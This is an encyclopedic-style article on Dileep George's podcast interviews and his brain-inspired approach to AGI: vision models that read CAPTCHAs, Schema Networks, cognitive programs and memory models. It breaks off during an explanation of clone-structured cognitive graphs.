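# Dileep George's podcast interviews on brain-inspired artificial general intelligence

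## The interviews and George's way of learning from the brain

Dileep George is an engineer and neuroscience researcher who wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and reason about as wide a range of tasks as people can. He has spent two decades trying to build it by working out what the human brain computes. In long podcast interviews, most of them from 2018 to 2020, he described his theory of how the brain sees and the software his company built from it, and explained why he doubted that neural networks trained on text would lead to AGI.

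George studied electrical engineering at IIT Bombay and then at Stanford, where he did his doctorate with Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2005, while still a doctoral student, he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, whose book *On Intelligence* had proposed a general theory of the cortex. There he helped develop hierarchical temporal memory, a model of how the cortex learns and reasons. He left in 2010 to start Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix, and the notes to Modern CTO Podcast's *Dileep George* list Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz among the backers. Vicarious pursued AGI while selling robotics to industry, and became known for a vision model that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. Alphabet, Google's parent company, later bought Vicarious and moved its robotics business to Intrinsic, another Alphabet company, and its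 researchers to DeepMind.

At DeepMind, George worked on agents with memory and planning. On 25 February 2026, the Astera Institute, a research organisation, announced that he would lead its AGI division as Head of AI. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Jed McCaleb (2026) put the programme's funding at more than $1 billion over the next decade. George works there alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose group studies how the brain produces perception.

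### The interviews

George appeared three times on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, in *BI 013 Dileep George* (2018), *BI 087 Dileep George* (2020) and *BI 093 Dileep George* (2020). The widest-ranging interview is *Dileep George* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which lasts more than two hours. *Common Sense as an Algorithmic Framework with Dileep George* (2020), on TWIML AI, covers common sense and language, and *Dileep George*, on The Trajectory, covers what people should want from AGI.

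| Interview | Host | Date | Subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Inspired 13 | Paul Middlebrooks | 11 October 2018 | Vicarious and AI for robots | No |
| Lex Fridman Podcast 115 | Lex Fridman | 14 August 2020 | The cortex, CAPTCHAs, GPT-3, memory, consciousness | Yes |
| Brain Inspired 87 | Paul Middlebrooks | 23 October 2020 | Running Vicarious; how the brain maps its surroundings | No |
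| TWIML AI 430 | Sam Charrington | 23 November 2020 | Common sense and language understanding | No |
| Brain Inspired 93 | Paul Middlebrooks | 29 December 2020 | A theory of the circuits joining cortex and thalamus | Yes |
| The Trajectory | Daniel Faggella | 11 May 2024 | Keeping strong AI as a tool | No |

Software generated both transcripts and garbled some technical words ("CAPTCHAs" became "captures" in the Fridman transcript), so anyone quoting George should check the audio. The shows published at most a summary or a list of topics for the other four episodes.

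### Some definitions

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles perception, planning and much else. Its neurons lie in roughly six layers. A cortical column is a small vertical group of neurons running through these layers, and columns have a similar structure across areas. George and others therefore think the cortex may be easier to understand than the older, more specialised parts of the brain, because a good account of one column might apply to the others.

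Signals from the eyes pass through a series of brain areas, each responding to more complex things than the one before. Feedforward connections carry signals onward, and feedback connections carry signals back. George told Fridman that feedback connections outnumber feedforward ones in the visual cortex.

Deep learning is the method behind most current AI. Engineers build a network of simple units in many layers and adjust the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit a large set of examples. George's models are instead probabilistic graphical models, in which each node stands for an uncertain fact, such as whether there is an edge at some spot in an image or whether the image contains a square. The links represent how these facts depend on one another.

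Suppose, using invented numbers, that an image has a 50% chance of containing a square. An edge appears at a certain spot 90% of the time when the square is present and 30% of the time when it is absent. A generative model works from causes to appearances, so it can produce typical images by first deciding whether there is a square and then whether to draw the edge. Inference works from appearances back to causes. If an edge appears, the probability of a square rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

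George uses "inference" to mean a search for the best explanation of the evidence, while engineers who work with neural networks use it for a single pass of data through a trained network. With thousands of linked nodes, this search requires evidence to travel up to the possible causes and expectations to travel back down, repeatedly, until the network settles on an explanation. He thinks the feedback connections serve this purpose.

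### From a finding to a model and back

George starts with the experimental literature. When his team had a question, such as what the sideways connections within a visual area do, they usually found that experimenters had already tested it carefully but had not built a working model of the answer.

One finding he learned this way is that the visual cortex represents the outlines of objects separately from their surfaces, although the two interact. He then asks what purpose this separation serves. In Brain Inspired, he and Middlebrooks described this approach as triangulation, in which George looks for ideas that make sense as neuroscience, as an algorithm and as a response to some regularity in the physical world. He thinks the separation of outlines and surfaces meets these criteria because it follows from the way natural images vary.

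The next step is to build a model, which George insists must do a whole job, such as recognising the objects in a scene, rather than reproduce a single effect seen in the laboratory. He says that biology supplies only hints, and that the builders of a working model have to fill in everything the hints leave out.

George then maps the finished model back onto the brain, which he compares to solving a jigsaw puzzle with well-established anatomy as the corner pieces. Signals from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that connects with the whole cortex, mostly arrive in layer 4, so the model's first computation belongs there. Layer 4 sends its output to layers 2 and 3, so the next computation belongs in those. One computation the model needed fit only in the thalamus. Placements like these suggest new experiments, and the results inform the next model.

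A listener asked whether George studies the brain at the level of synapses, neurons or columns. He declined to choose, because any cutoff might exclude a mechanism that turns out to matter. He looks as deep as he needs to and, at every level, ignores whatever doesn't affect information processing.

The model's fit with the cortex is weaker evidence than the jigsaw image suggests. George himself says the fit is no surprise, since the clues came from the cortex. It shows that the theory is consistent with known anatomy but does not rule out other theories that would fit the same clues. Only a prediction about wiring that nobody has yet examined could start to distinguish between them.

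### Why he would not simulate the brain

A more direct route would be to copy the brain in detail. Henry Markram's Blue Brain project set out to do that with elaborate electrical models of individual neurons, wired together according to experimentally measured connection statistics. George told Lex Fridman that the neuron models describe real mechanisms and are about right for a single cell.

He objects that nobody would know what to do when the simulation failed to behave like a brain. Without a theory of what the parts contribute, the only remedy is to add more detail. Researchers can tune a large simulated network until its oscillations match rhythms recorded from real brains, but almost any large collection of simulated neurons will oscillate. He compares the project to modelling one transistor almost perfectly and then wiring up millions of them by guesswork in the hope of getting a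 microprocessor. People who design microprocessors start with Boolean logic, work out how to implement it with logic gates, and only then ask how to make gates from transistors.

This is a strong argument against using simulation to build intelligence. It is weaker against using simulation to organise measurements or to study how a drug affects a circuit, because those uses don't require the simulation to think.

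Fridman replied by bringing up *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a processor whose workings engineers already understood. The tools failed to reveal how it worked, and Fridman concluded that "we're screwed". George knew the paper and thought it went too far. He said that by its methods, "even an electrical engineer would not understand microprocessors". He thought that neuroscientists do find valuable things, but that somebody has to painstakingly assemble the findings into a computational account.

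In that answer, George agrees with the paper that data and standard analyses will not yield an explanation by themselves. He finds the new wiring maps of the brain beautiful but likewise insufficient. He differs from the pessimists only in thinking that a person with the right engineering background can supply what is missing. He therefore advises students who want to understand the brain in order to build one to study computer science or electrical engineering and pick up the neuroscience on the side.

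### Where he departs from biology

George also rejects what he calls "slavishly mimicking" the brain. His example is convolution, the core operation in many image-recognition networks. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so what it learns at one position applies at all the others. The visual cortex also has local detectors, but it does not copy them across the visual field, and those serving the centre of gaze differ greatly from those serving the edges. George calls convolution a very good engineering trick for sharing training between positions. He expects it to become useless once robots have eyes and heads that move.

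At Numenta, he and Hawkins disagreed over how far to take such liberties with learning rules, the procedures by which a network changes its connections. George did not want to discard a rule because it looked biologically implausible, since researchers keep discovering new mechanisms in neurons. Backpropagation, the standard training method in deep learning, is one way to work out which connections deserve credit for a good prediction, and he thinks the brain must solve that problem somehow. George still finds the broad ideas of *On Intelligence* sound, though he adds that they are general enough to fit deep learning as well.

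George accepts much tighter constraints from biology on inference than on learning. An experimenter can show an animal a picture, time the response and trace the steps in between, whereas learning is far harder to observe. It is sensible to let biology constrain the model where the measurements are good. This is also George's side of a dispute with Hawkins from about ten years earlier, and George said he did not know what Hawkins had come to think since.

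George's favourite defence of learning from the brain comes from the history of flight. When people in AI cite aeroplanes, which do not flap their wings, as proof that engineers can ignore nature, he answers that the Wright brothers learned from birds that flapping was unnecessary. Their notebooks describe buzzards soaring without a wingbeat, and from such observations they concluded that control was the hard problem and propulsion could wait. Rivals who focused on powerful engines were working on the wrong problem.

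The story is a good one and corrects a lazy slogan, but we know which feature of birds mattered only because the aeroplane flew. Earlier inventors also watched birds, and some built flapping machines. Someone studying the cortex today has no such hindsight. The feedback connections George puts at the centre of his theory could turn out to be essential to intelligence or, like flapping, something a machine can do without.

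### AI that borrowed little from the brain

AI began with the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical switch, sketching the first artificial neural network. More recent developments are a difficulty for George. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between the two fields for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection is real and gaining momentum but narrow, and that much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. AI's recent achievements, he wrote, owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

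The transformer, the design behind today's language models, differs from the brain in several ways. About ten years ago, the usual choice for speech and text was the recurrent network, which has loops that carry information from one moment to the next, as circuits in the brain do. Transformers, introduced in 2017, dropped the loops. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists the other differences. A transformer has no internal sense of time and tracks word order only through a position tag on each word. Its working memory is outside the network, in the growing text that it processes again at every step. To score how strongly each pair of words is related, its "attention" multiplies two sets of activity together, an awkward operation for neurons.

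In a 2024 paper quoted in *The promise of NeuroAI*, Sam Gershman reverses George's order of work. He argues that the strongest constraints on algorithms come from engineering problems, and that the resulting algorithms often turn out to be good models of the brain. George looks to the structure of the world as well as the brain, so their views are closer than they sound. They differ over whether neuroscience adds anything that people would not have had to discover anyway to solve hard engineering problems.

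Two commentaries in The Transmitter responded to Duarte. One argued that citations miss the ideas people bring with them when they move between the fields, and the other that many design choices in current AI parallel properties attributed to the brain. The first point is fair, but the parallels are weaker evidence of influence, because engineers can arrive at a brain-like solution without studying the brain.

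Powerful AI has not required close study of the brain. George made a milder claim in 2020, that the brain should be "one input", and an extremely helpful one, but the most capable systems have done without much of that help. His case is stronger on how much a system needs in order to learn. Duarte grants that the brain is still more efficient and flexible than machines, and McCaleb, who calls the results of scaling transformers remarkable, is funding George's team to find out whether those qualities can be engineered.

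## How George explains vision, and the model that read CAPTCHAs

George thinks people see a mixture of what reaches their eyes and what their brains expect. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the visual system builds a model of how objects behave and constantly projects it back onto the world. Fridman suggested that the brain calculates the difference between its expectation and the input. George preferred to say that the brain looks for the best explanation of the input, given what it already knows.

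His anatomical evidence is the abundance of feedback connections, which would have no obvious purpose if vision only passed signals forward. Counting connections doesn't reveal what they do, so the timing experiments he cites are more informative. In one, researchers showed a textured triangle on a textured background and recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Activity settled on the triangle's edges first, then filled in the surface from the edges inwards.

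His favourite example is the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion made of three black discs, each with a wedge cut out like Pac-Man. The wedges mark the corners of a triangle, and people see faint edges between them across the blank paper. Some neurons that respond to those blank places signal an edge anyway, but later than they would for a real edge. George concludes that feedback from higher areas makes them fire. The delay is good evidence that the signal comes from the surrounding context, but weaker evidence for feedback, because signals from neighbouring neurons in the same area could also arrive late. George's own model of the illusion uses both kinds of signal.

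### Explaining away

If the brain looks for the best explanation, it needs a way to choose between causes that would produce the same evidence. George illustrates this with a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Someone who hears the alarm suspects a burglar, but becomes less suspicious when the radio reports an earthquake, because the earthquake explains away the alarm.

George gave no numbers, so these are illustrative. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are independent, each has a 1% chance of happening on a given day, and the alarm sounds if and only if at least one of them happens. The chance of an alarm is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%. Since a burglary always triggers the alarm, the probability of a burglary after the alarm sounds is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50%. Once the radio confirms an earthquake, the alarm would have sounded with or without a burglar, so it is no longer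 evidence of one, and the probability of a burglary returns to 1%.

In a CAPTCHA, the letters are the causes and the dark pixels are the evidence. An "r" pushed up against an "n" looks like an "m", and someone who saw only that patch could reasonably read it as one. The mistake becomes apparent only when the reader tries to explain the whole string, and the overall explanation then outweighs the strong local evidence for an "m".

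A neural network can also learn to read the crowded pair correctly from enough examples of crowded pairs. George calls this amortised inference. Training covers the combinations in advance, and the network then answers in a single pass. He wanted a system that learns the individual letters and works out a new combination when one appears.

*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) shows the strengths and limits of amortised inference by training networks on artificial CAPTCHAs, one style at a time. The networks read those styles quickly and very accurately but were brittle, and improving the program that generated the training images made them more robust. If training covers enough variation, a network's answers may be indistinguishable from those of a system that reasons on the spot, so only tests on combinations absent from training can tell the two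 apart.

### How the Recursive Cortical Network works

Vicarious built the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) to do this kind of inference. George and his colleagues described it in a 2017 *Science* paper, "A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based ...". Because RCN is a generative model, it can draw letters as well as read them.

The RCN represents an outline as a hierarchy of parts, called features. A square has four corners, for example, and each corner is made of short line segments. Pools between the levels group slight variants of the same part, such as one line in several nearby positions. A corner therefore still counts as a corner when its lines move a little. Convolutional networks also alternate between detecting features and pooling them, and George told Fridman that the forward path of the RCN has a similar structure.

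Pooling alone could produce jagged outlines when the model runs in reverse to draw something. Each pool would choose its variant independently, so one stretch of a line might shift left while the next shifted right. Lateral connections between neighbouring pools enforce compatible choices, which lets the RCN tolerate large distortions without accepting the right parts in the wrong arrangement.

The RCN represents surfaces with a separate grid of nodes and assumes that neighbouring patches have similar colour and texture unless a contour runs between them. Because it represents shape and surface separately, it can recognise a familiar letter in an unfamiliar colour or pattern. It also models objects separately from their background.

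George wanted a model that higher-level thought could control, because he sees perception as the basis for concepts. He told Fridman that people have seen the Google logo many times without knowing the colour of its "e", yet can easily imagine the letter in another colour or stretched. The RCN likewise gives up photographic detail in order to have parts that it can change separately.

To read an image, the nodes exchange messages about how well the evidence supports each possibility. A fast forward pass identifies likely letters, including false ones like the "m". A backward pass then determines which parts of the image each of the strongest candidates would account for. The passes repeat as the candidates compete.

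*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the competition with a network of three features and three pixels. Feature A turns on the first two pixels, feature C turns on the last two, and feature B turns on all three. When all the pixels are on, the first forward pass makes every feature look likely. Each feature then sends a message back down, and the network divides the evidence from each pixel among the features that could have caused it. B accounts for all three pixels by itself, so A and C lose support and turn off.

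A and C together would explain the pixels equally well, but the model assumes that any feature is more likely to be absent than present. If each had a 10% chance of being present (an invented figure), B alone would be nine times as probable as A and C without B. This message-passing method is not guaranteed to find the best answer in a network with loops, such as the RCN, but it often works well in practice.

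The RCN doesn't learn by backpropagation. Amin explains in *Recursive Cortical Network* that the published code begins with a map of the edges in a training image. It selects an edge, suppresses the others within a certain radius, and repeats this, storing the orientation and position of each edge it keeps. The RCN needs so few examples partly because it takes the shape from a clean image and relies on the pools and lateral connections to handle distortions.

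### What it achieved

CAPTCHAs suited George's purpose because their main defence was to crowd letters together. *The End is Nigh*, a 2014 paper from Google, explains that the standard solver first cut the image into characters and then identified each one. Crowding defeats this method because it is hard to know where to cut without knowing what the letters are. The RCN finds the letters and their boundaries in the same search.

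Vicarious reported in *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) that one model, the RCN, read 66.6% of CAPTCHAs from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. A type of CAPTCHA is usually considered ineffective once a program can read 1% of its examples. For reCAPTCHA, the RCN had learned from five examples of each character, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*, and these were clean characters instead of CAPTCHA strings. People scored 87.4% on reCAPTCHA, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017).

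The researchers compared the RCN with a convolutional network that reached 89.9% accuracy after training on 2.3 million images. An article carried by GI-Radar noted that the network's accuracy fell severely when the researchers slightly widened the spacing between letters. Vicarious found that the RCN coped with the same change, and that it could reach up to 90% when engineers optimised it for a single style. The two methods were about equally accurate at their best, but the RCN needed far less data. It also outperformed neural networks on a benchmark for reading text in photographs, with 300 times less training data.

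These comparisons are based on the number of training images and leave out the knowledge people built into the model. Vicarious acknowledged this and called the built-in structure "scaffolding," comparing it to what evolution gave the cortex. The results are strong evidence that good assumptions can replace a lot of data, but not that the assumptions had to come from the brain.

The team also tested the RCN on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. George recalled to Fridman that the model needed tens or hundreds of examples to reach 95% accuracy, which was better than other systems of the time. *Reference implementation of Recursive Cortical Network (RCN)*, the instructions for the published code as copied by the GitHub user sloanyyc, gives an accuracy of about 97.7% on the full set of 10,000 test images after training on 1,000. It also gives about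 90% after training on 100, but that test used only 20 images, so one mistake would change the score by five points.

### From the model back to the cortex

George mapped the RCN back onto the brain like a jigsaw puzzle. He discussed the resulting theory on Brain Inspired in December 2020, when it was a preprint he had not yet submitted to a journal. Science Advances published it in February 2025.

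The theory treats a cortical column as a yes-or-no variable, such as whether there is an edge at a certain spot or whether the letter "B" is present. All the neurons in the column deal with the same feature, but each layer relates it to a different kind of evidence.

| Part of the circuit | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Carries feedback from higher areas |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Check that contours continue into neighbouring columns, pool variants and send the result onward |
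| Layer 4 | Adds up the incoming evidence for the feature |
| Layer 5 | Repeats the contour check with feedback included, and computes the final belief that the feature is present |
| Layer 6 | Sends feedback to lower areas |
| Thalamus | Divides evidence among competing causes |

Layer 5 repeats some of the work of layers 2 and 3 because neurons send signals in only one direction. Messages travel both ways along each link in the RCN, so the brain would need separate neurons for each direction.

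Explaining away is the computation that fit only in the thalamus. If a pixel is probably on and either of two features could have caused it, the thalamus would send most of the evidence to the feature with more support from elsewhere. George describes attention as an extreme case, in which the brain fixes one feature as present and interprets everything else on that assumption. A second route runs from layers 2 and 3 to the next area, bypassing the thalamus. George and colleagues suggest that this faster route could alert an animal to something unexpected.

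This theory competes with predictive coding. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* (Shipp, 2024) describes predictive coding as a system in which higher areas send predictions down and receive errors back. In the standard version, the brain subtracts the prediction from the input and passes on only what is left. George told Brain Inspired that subtraction is correct only under the restrictive assumptions of a linear model and normally distributed noise. In his theory, feedback can strengthen evidence that agrees with it as well as suppress evidence that doesn't. He was happy to accept that prediction errors might drive learning, which his theory doesn't cover.

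George and colleagues tested the theory by simulating known visual effects. An RCN trained on regular shapes filled in the missing edges of figures like the Kanizsa triangle. In the simulated column facing the blank area, the layer 4 neurons stayed silent, while other neurons turned on later as context arrived. The model also reproduced neon colour spreading, in which colour appears to fill an illusory shape and stop at its edge. Like people, it recognised an object more easily when something covered part of it than when the same part had been erased, because a covering object explains why the part is missing.

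These simulations show that the RCN's method of inference can produce the effects, but the roles listed in the table for the layers and the thalamus remain hypotheses. Success with illusory edges is particularly weak evidence for those roles, because George and Hawkins (2009), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, had already modelled such edges with a different system, hierarchical temporal memory.

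The theory makes predictions that experimenters could check. For instance, it implies that neurons in layer 5 inhibit one another in the same pattern as those in layers 2 and 3, though the 2025 paper notes that detailed data on this are missing. But the paper also allows some calculations to take place in either of two layers, which makes the theory harder to refute. It calls the proposed wiring a starting point. George told Brain Inspired that he was very confident of the general direction but that the model still had fundamental problems to fix.

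### The dispute over hype

Fridman asked George about critics who thought Vicarious had oversold its work. He mentioned Reddit's machine-learning forum but did not cite a particular critic or technical objection. He said that companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Vicarious were in something of a race to generate hype, and that the phrase "brain-inspired" attracts the public and irritates researchers.

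Sceptics had some reason to doubt Vicarious. The company announced its success with CAPTCHAs in 2013 under the headline "Vicarious AI Passes First Turing Test", and co-founder D. Scott Phoenix called it the first time that anyone had achieved "this distinctively human act of perception". Vicarious did not publish the details of the model and its algorithms until 2017, so outsiders could do little to check the claim before then.

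George replied that Science is a hard journal to publish in and that he stood by the paper's ideas, especially feedback, lateral connections and the search for a single best explanation of a scene. He said that he puzzles over the details of biology and does not use "brain-inspired" as a marketing term. He thought much of the scepticism was a bandwagon effect. He recalled that the paper had presented the RCN as an alternative to deep learning, but the journal's press office announced it as a new deep learning model that solves CAPTCHAs.

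The anecdote is a fair complaint about fashion, but it doesn't address what Vicarious said in 2013. The published results are a better defence, and by 2017 the company was making more modest claims. It called the RCN a small step, still far from recognising the letter "A" as flexibly as people do. This referred to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had called that the central problem of AI. George told Fridman that an "A" could be made of leaves or two people leaning against each other.

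### Reading unseen CAPTCHAs

George also told Fridman in 2020 that CAPTCHAs remained unsolved in the human sense. A five-year-old who has just learned the alphabet can read a new style without any examples of it. George didn't think any system could read a style that was absent from its training. He made no exception for the RCN, saying only that its techniques made it quick to develop a solver for a new style.

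Multimodal models (language models that also accept images) have since done much of what he described. In *IllusionCAPTCHA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini text CAPTCHAs collected from websites, with 30 images of each type. They first asked for an answer without giving examples, then prompted the models to reason step by step.

| Type of text CAPTCHA | GPT-4o | Gemini | GPT-4o, step by step | Gemini, step by step |
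|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | 77% | 73% | 90% | 83% |
| Added noise | 70% | 73% | 73% | 67% |
| Overlapping letters | 67% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Noise and overlap | 37% | 23% | 50% | 43% |

Both models, released in 2024, could read most of the simpler CAPTCHAs without examples in the prompt, and companies have since released much stronger models. The images came from public websites, so the two models may have seen the same styles in training. George's practical challenge had therefore become much easier for machines, but the results don't settle his stricter claim about unseen styles.

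*MCA-Bench* (2025) reports scores of over 96% on simple CAPTCHA tasks and as low as 2.5% on complex ones that require interaction or several steps of reasoning. The model was trained separately for each task, so these scores don't measure performance on unseen styles either.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven newer models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 18 types of visual CAPTCHA, none of which used distorted text. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognition, but had trouble clicking on exact points, clicking objects in order and counting dice. When the researchers redesigned an animal-selection puzzle to require precise pointing and counting, the success rate of the best models fell from over 95% to zero.

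Ding and colleagues also built a CAPTCHA from visual illusions. GPT-4o and Gemini failed it every time, while about 87% of the human participants passed on their first attempt. The researchers chose the incorrect answer options to mislead language models, so the failures don't measure perception alone.

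## What George says general intelligence needs

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, George tested ideas about language by telling Fridman that Sally had pounded a nail into the ceiling, then asking whether the nail was horizontal or vertical. Fridman said it was vertical, and explained that he had pictured the scene. George said he could go on to ask whether Sally was standing on something, and whether it could have been a light bulb.

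The sentence about Sally contains none of these answers. George thinks people find them by simulating the scene, using knowledge they mostly acquire by age five from seeing and handling things. He thinks this knowledge is held in the visual and motor systems and that language only gives access to it. He summed this up as "language is simulation control", meaning that words determine which scene to simulate and what to look for in it.

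Fridman's mental picture is weak evidence that he used it to reach the answer. Someone who knew that nails go in at right angles to a surface and that ceilings are horizontal could answer without imagining anything. George accepts that quick associations are often enough, but says he can easily invent questions where they give the wrong answer. The light bulb question is a better example than the nail question because few people have encountered it before.

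### Concepts before language

George distinguishes concepts from associations between words. A program that reads enough text can learn an association, such as that cows are often on grass. In his view, a concept is an abstraction from experience that a person can simulate and connect back to the real world. He thinks any real understanding of language requires such concepts.

To show that they don't depend on words, George imagined asking a stranger who didn't share a language with him to move all the red cups from a kitchen counter. He could show the stranger one picture of the cups on the counter and another of them in their new place. The stranger would have to work out what had happened between the two.

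Fridman suggested that this put George at odds with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who he said puts language at the bottom of everything. George said he disagreed with Chomsky "completely on so many levels", including universal grammar, the theory that people are born with the basic structure of language, but he didn't give his reasons. The cup example supports only the narrower point that people can share a task without sharing a language, which someone who believes in universal grammar could accept.

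### The parts of the design

George says general intelligence needs a perceptual model that higher-level thought can control, a model of how things change, and concepts that can run as programs. It also needs a memory for single events, and language connected to all of these. He told Fridman that Vicarious had worked through the first three once, and he called the result "version 0.1".

The RCN handled perception, and higher-level thought could change its parts separately. George also wanted the system to imagine events, such as something hitting a bottle. Vicarious was named for this ability to try things out in the mind.

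George does not expect a generally intelligent system to be good at everything. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) cite the "no free lunch" theorem that no single algorithm can be efficient at all problems. Assumptions make learning faster but narrow the range of problems a learner can solve. They therefore look to the brain for assumptions specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to cover the problems people handle well. The notes to George's December 2020 interview on Brain Inspired list "AGI vs. AHI vs. AUI" as a topic but do not define the last two terms.

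### Learning cause and effect from a video game

Vicarious modeled how things change with the Schema Network. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) tested it on Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

The network receives a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, and learns small rules called schemas. A schema has a set of conditions and one result. For example, if the ball hits a brick of a certain colour, the player gains a point. A schema applies only when all its conditions hold, but when several schemas predict the same result, any one of them is enough. The same schema can apply to different objects in different places.

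Training adds one schema at a time. Each new schema must make no false predictions in the data and account for something the existing schemas miss. Training then removes any conditions the schema doesn't need. To plan, the network picks the earliest reward that looks reachable, assumes it will happen, and works backwards to the actions that would cause it.

Kansky and colleagues compared the Schema Network with A3C, a leading method at the time, which trained a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. They trained A3C on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout and the Schema Network on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. They then changed the game and tested both without further training.

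| Change to the game | Average score, A3C | Average score, Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A3C's averages come from the best two of its five training runs, which favored it in the comparison. The researchers also gave it information about the objects, so having that information does not alone explain why the Schema Network did better. A3C had learned which moves worked in one layout, whereas the Schema Network had learned how the ball, paddle and bricks behaved, which stayed the same when the layout changed.

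Another test gives weaker support. The player now lost a point for some colours of brick, and the researchers put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 and A3C 1.55, but the gap was smaller than either method's standard deviation.

Breakout also suits the method unusually well. Its rules never vary, everything in it moves in discrete steps, and the researchers gave the network a perfect description of every object. The learning method cannot handle data in which the same situation leads to two different outcomes, so the researchers removed such cases, which would be common outside a game.

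### Concepts as programs

*Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2018; published in *Science Robotics* in 2019) turns George's problem of the red cups into an experiment. It introduces a software machine called the Visual Cognitive Computer, which has a hand, an eye with a movable gaze, a vision system similar to the RCN, a model of how objects move, and a "blackboard" for imagined objects. Its instructions include attending to a colour, grabbing an object and moving it until it hits something.

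On this machine, a concept is a program that turns each "before" picture into its "after" picture. One task was to move the central object to the right edge and put a second object where the first had been. The machine has no instruction for remembering a location, so the program that the search found left the gaze on the empty spot and brought the second object to it. In another task, the program arranged small circles into a ring by first imagining a large circle that was in neither picture.

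The number of possible programs grows too quickly with length for the search to try them all. So it began with very short programs and recorded which instructions tended to follow which. It used those patterns to try the most probable longer programs first, and updated the patterns after each round. Neural networks took the pictures as input and predicted details such as which colour to attend to.

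The researchers wrote 546 concepts, with hand-written programs of 4 to 23 instructions. The best version of the search found programs for 535 of them after trying up to three million candidates. Trying a million took about ten minutes on one processor core. Most concepts needed only a few pairs of pictures, and performance levelled off after about five pairs. Each program the search found worked on all 50 new test images for its concept, which had different objects and backgrounds.

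The neural networks contributed a lot to this result. Without their guidance, the search found programs for only 150 concepts, and none of those programs was longer than 12 instructions. The system combines program search with neural networks, so it is poor evidence that deep learning is unnecessary.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also ran five of the programs on two robots that had never seen a demonstration of the tasks. A UR5 arm succeeded in more than 90% of trials and failed when objects slipped out of its gripper. An ageing Baxter robot with a blurry camera succeeded in about 70%. The researchers also combined two concepts to have a robot separate lemons from limes.

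The robot trials are strong evidence that a program learned from simple drawings can control a real arm. They are weaker evidence that the system can interpret an unfamiliar scene, because the researchers chose starting arrangements for which the program already gave the right answer in the machine's imagination. The researchers also assumed that vision and the model of movement had already been learned, and restricted the tasks to objects that slid across a table and stopped on contact. Since they designed the instructions for such tasks, the high success rate doesn't show that the same instructions would suit everyday concepts.

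### Robots as product and test

Vicarious worked on robotics both as a business and for research. George told Fridman that the company was using the RCN to help robots pick up and track objects, where its ability to learn from little data was useful.

In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George and colleagues gave a scientific reason for working on practical tasks. If an idea taken from the brain is right, a model that uses it should learn from little data and cope with unfamiliar conditions. A robot is a demanding test of both, because objects slip and lighting changes.

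A commercial robot is less useful for finding out why something works. Engineers with a customer to satisfy will use any method that helps, so a product's success doesn't show which of its parts were responsible. George gave Fridman no figures comparing Vicarious's robots with competitors'.

### Remembering single events

The RCN, Schema Networks and cognitive programs capture patterns that recur. George told Fridman that intelligence also needs episodic memory, a record of things that happen once. After one bad experience, a person should be able to recognise a similar situation and be careful.

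George proposed that the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex that is important for memory and navigation, stores a sequence of pointers. Each pointer refers to something the cortex can already represent, as an entry in a library catalogue refers to a book without containing its text. When a person remembers an event, the hippocampus goes through the pointers in order and the cortex recreates what they refer to.

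Retrieval begins when the cortex interprets a new situation and the hippocampus finds a match on its timeline. The hippocampus can then drive the cortex through the earlier experience, which affects what the person expects to see next. George stressed that this was a hypothesis and joked that "we're making this up". If he is right, memories should change as the cortex's model of the world changes, because the cortex rebuilds them at each recall.

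### Making maps from hidden copies

George's more detailed model of the hippocampus is the clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG), one of the main subjects of his October 2020 interview on Brain Inspired. The episode's notes introduce it with the example of a restaurant bill, which looks the same every time, though whether to pay it or let a date pay depends on the context.

Suppose a model trains equally often on the sequences A-B-C and D-B-E. If it predicts from the last symbol alone, it gives C and E a 50% chance each after B. A comes first half the time and B always follows it, so the model gives A-B-C a 25% probability. It gives the same probability to A-B-E, which never occurs in training.

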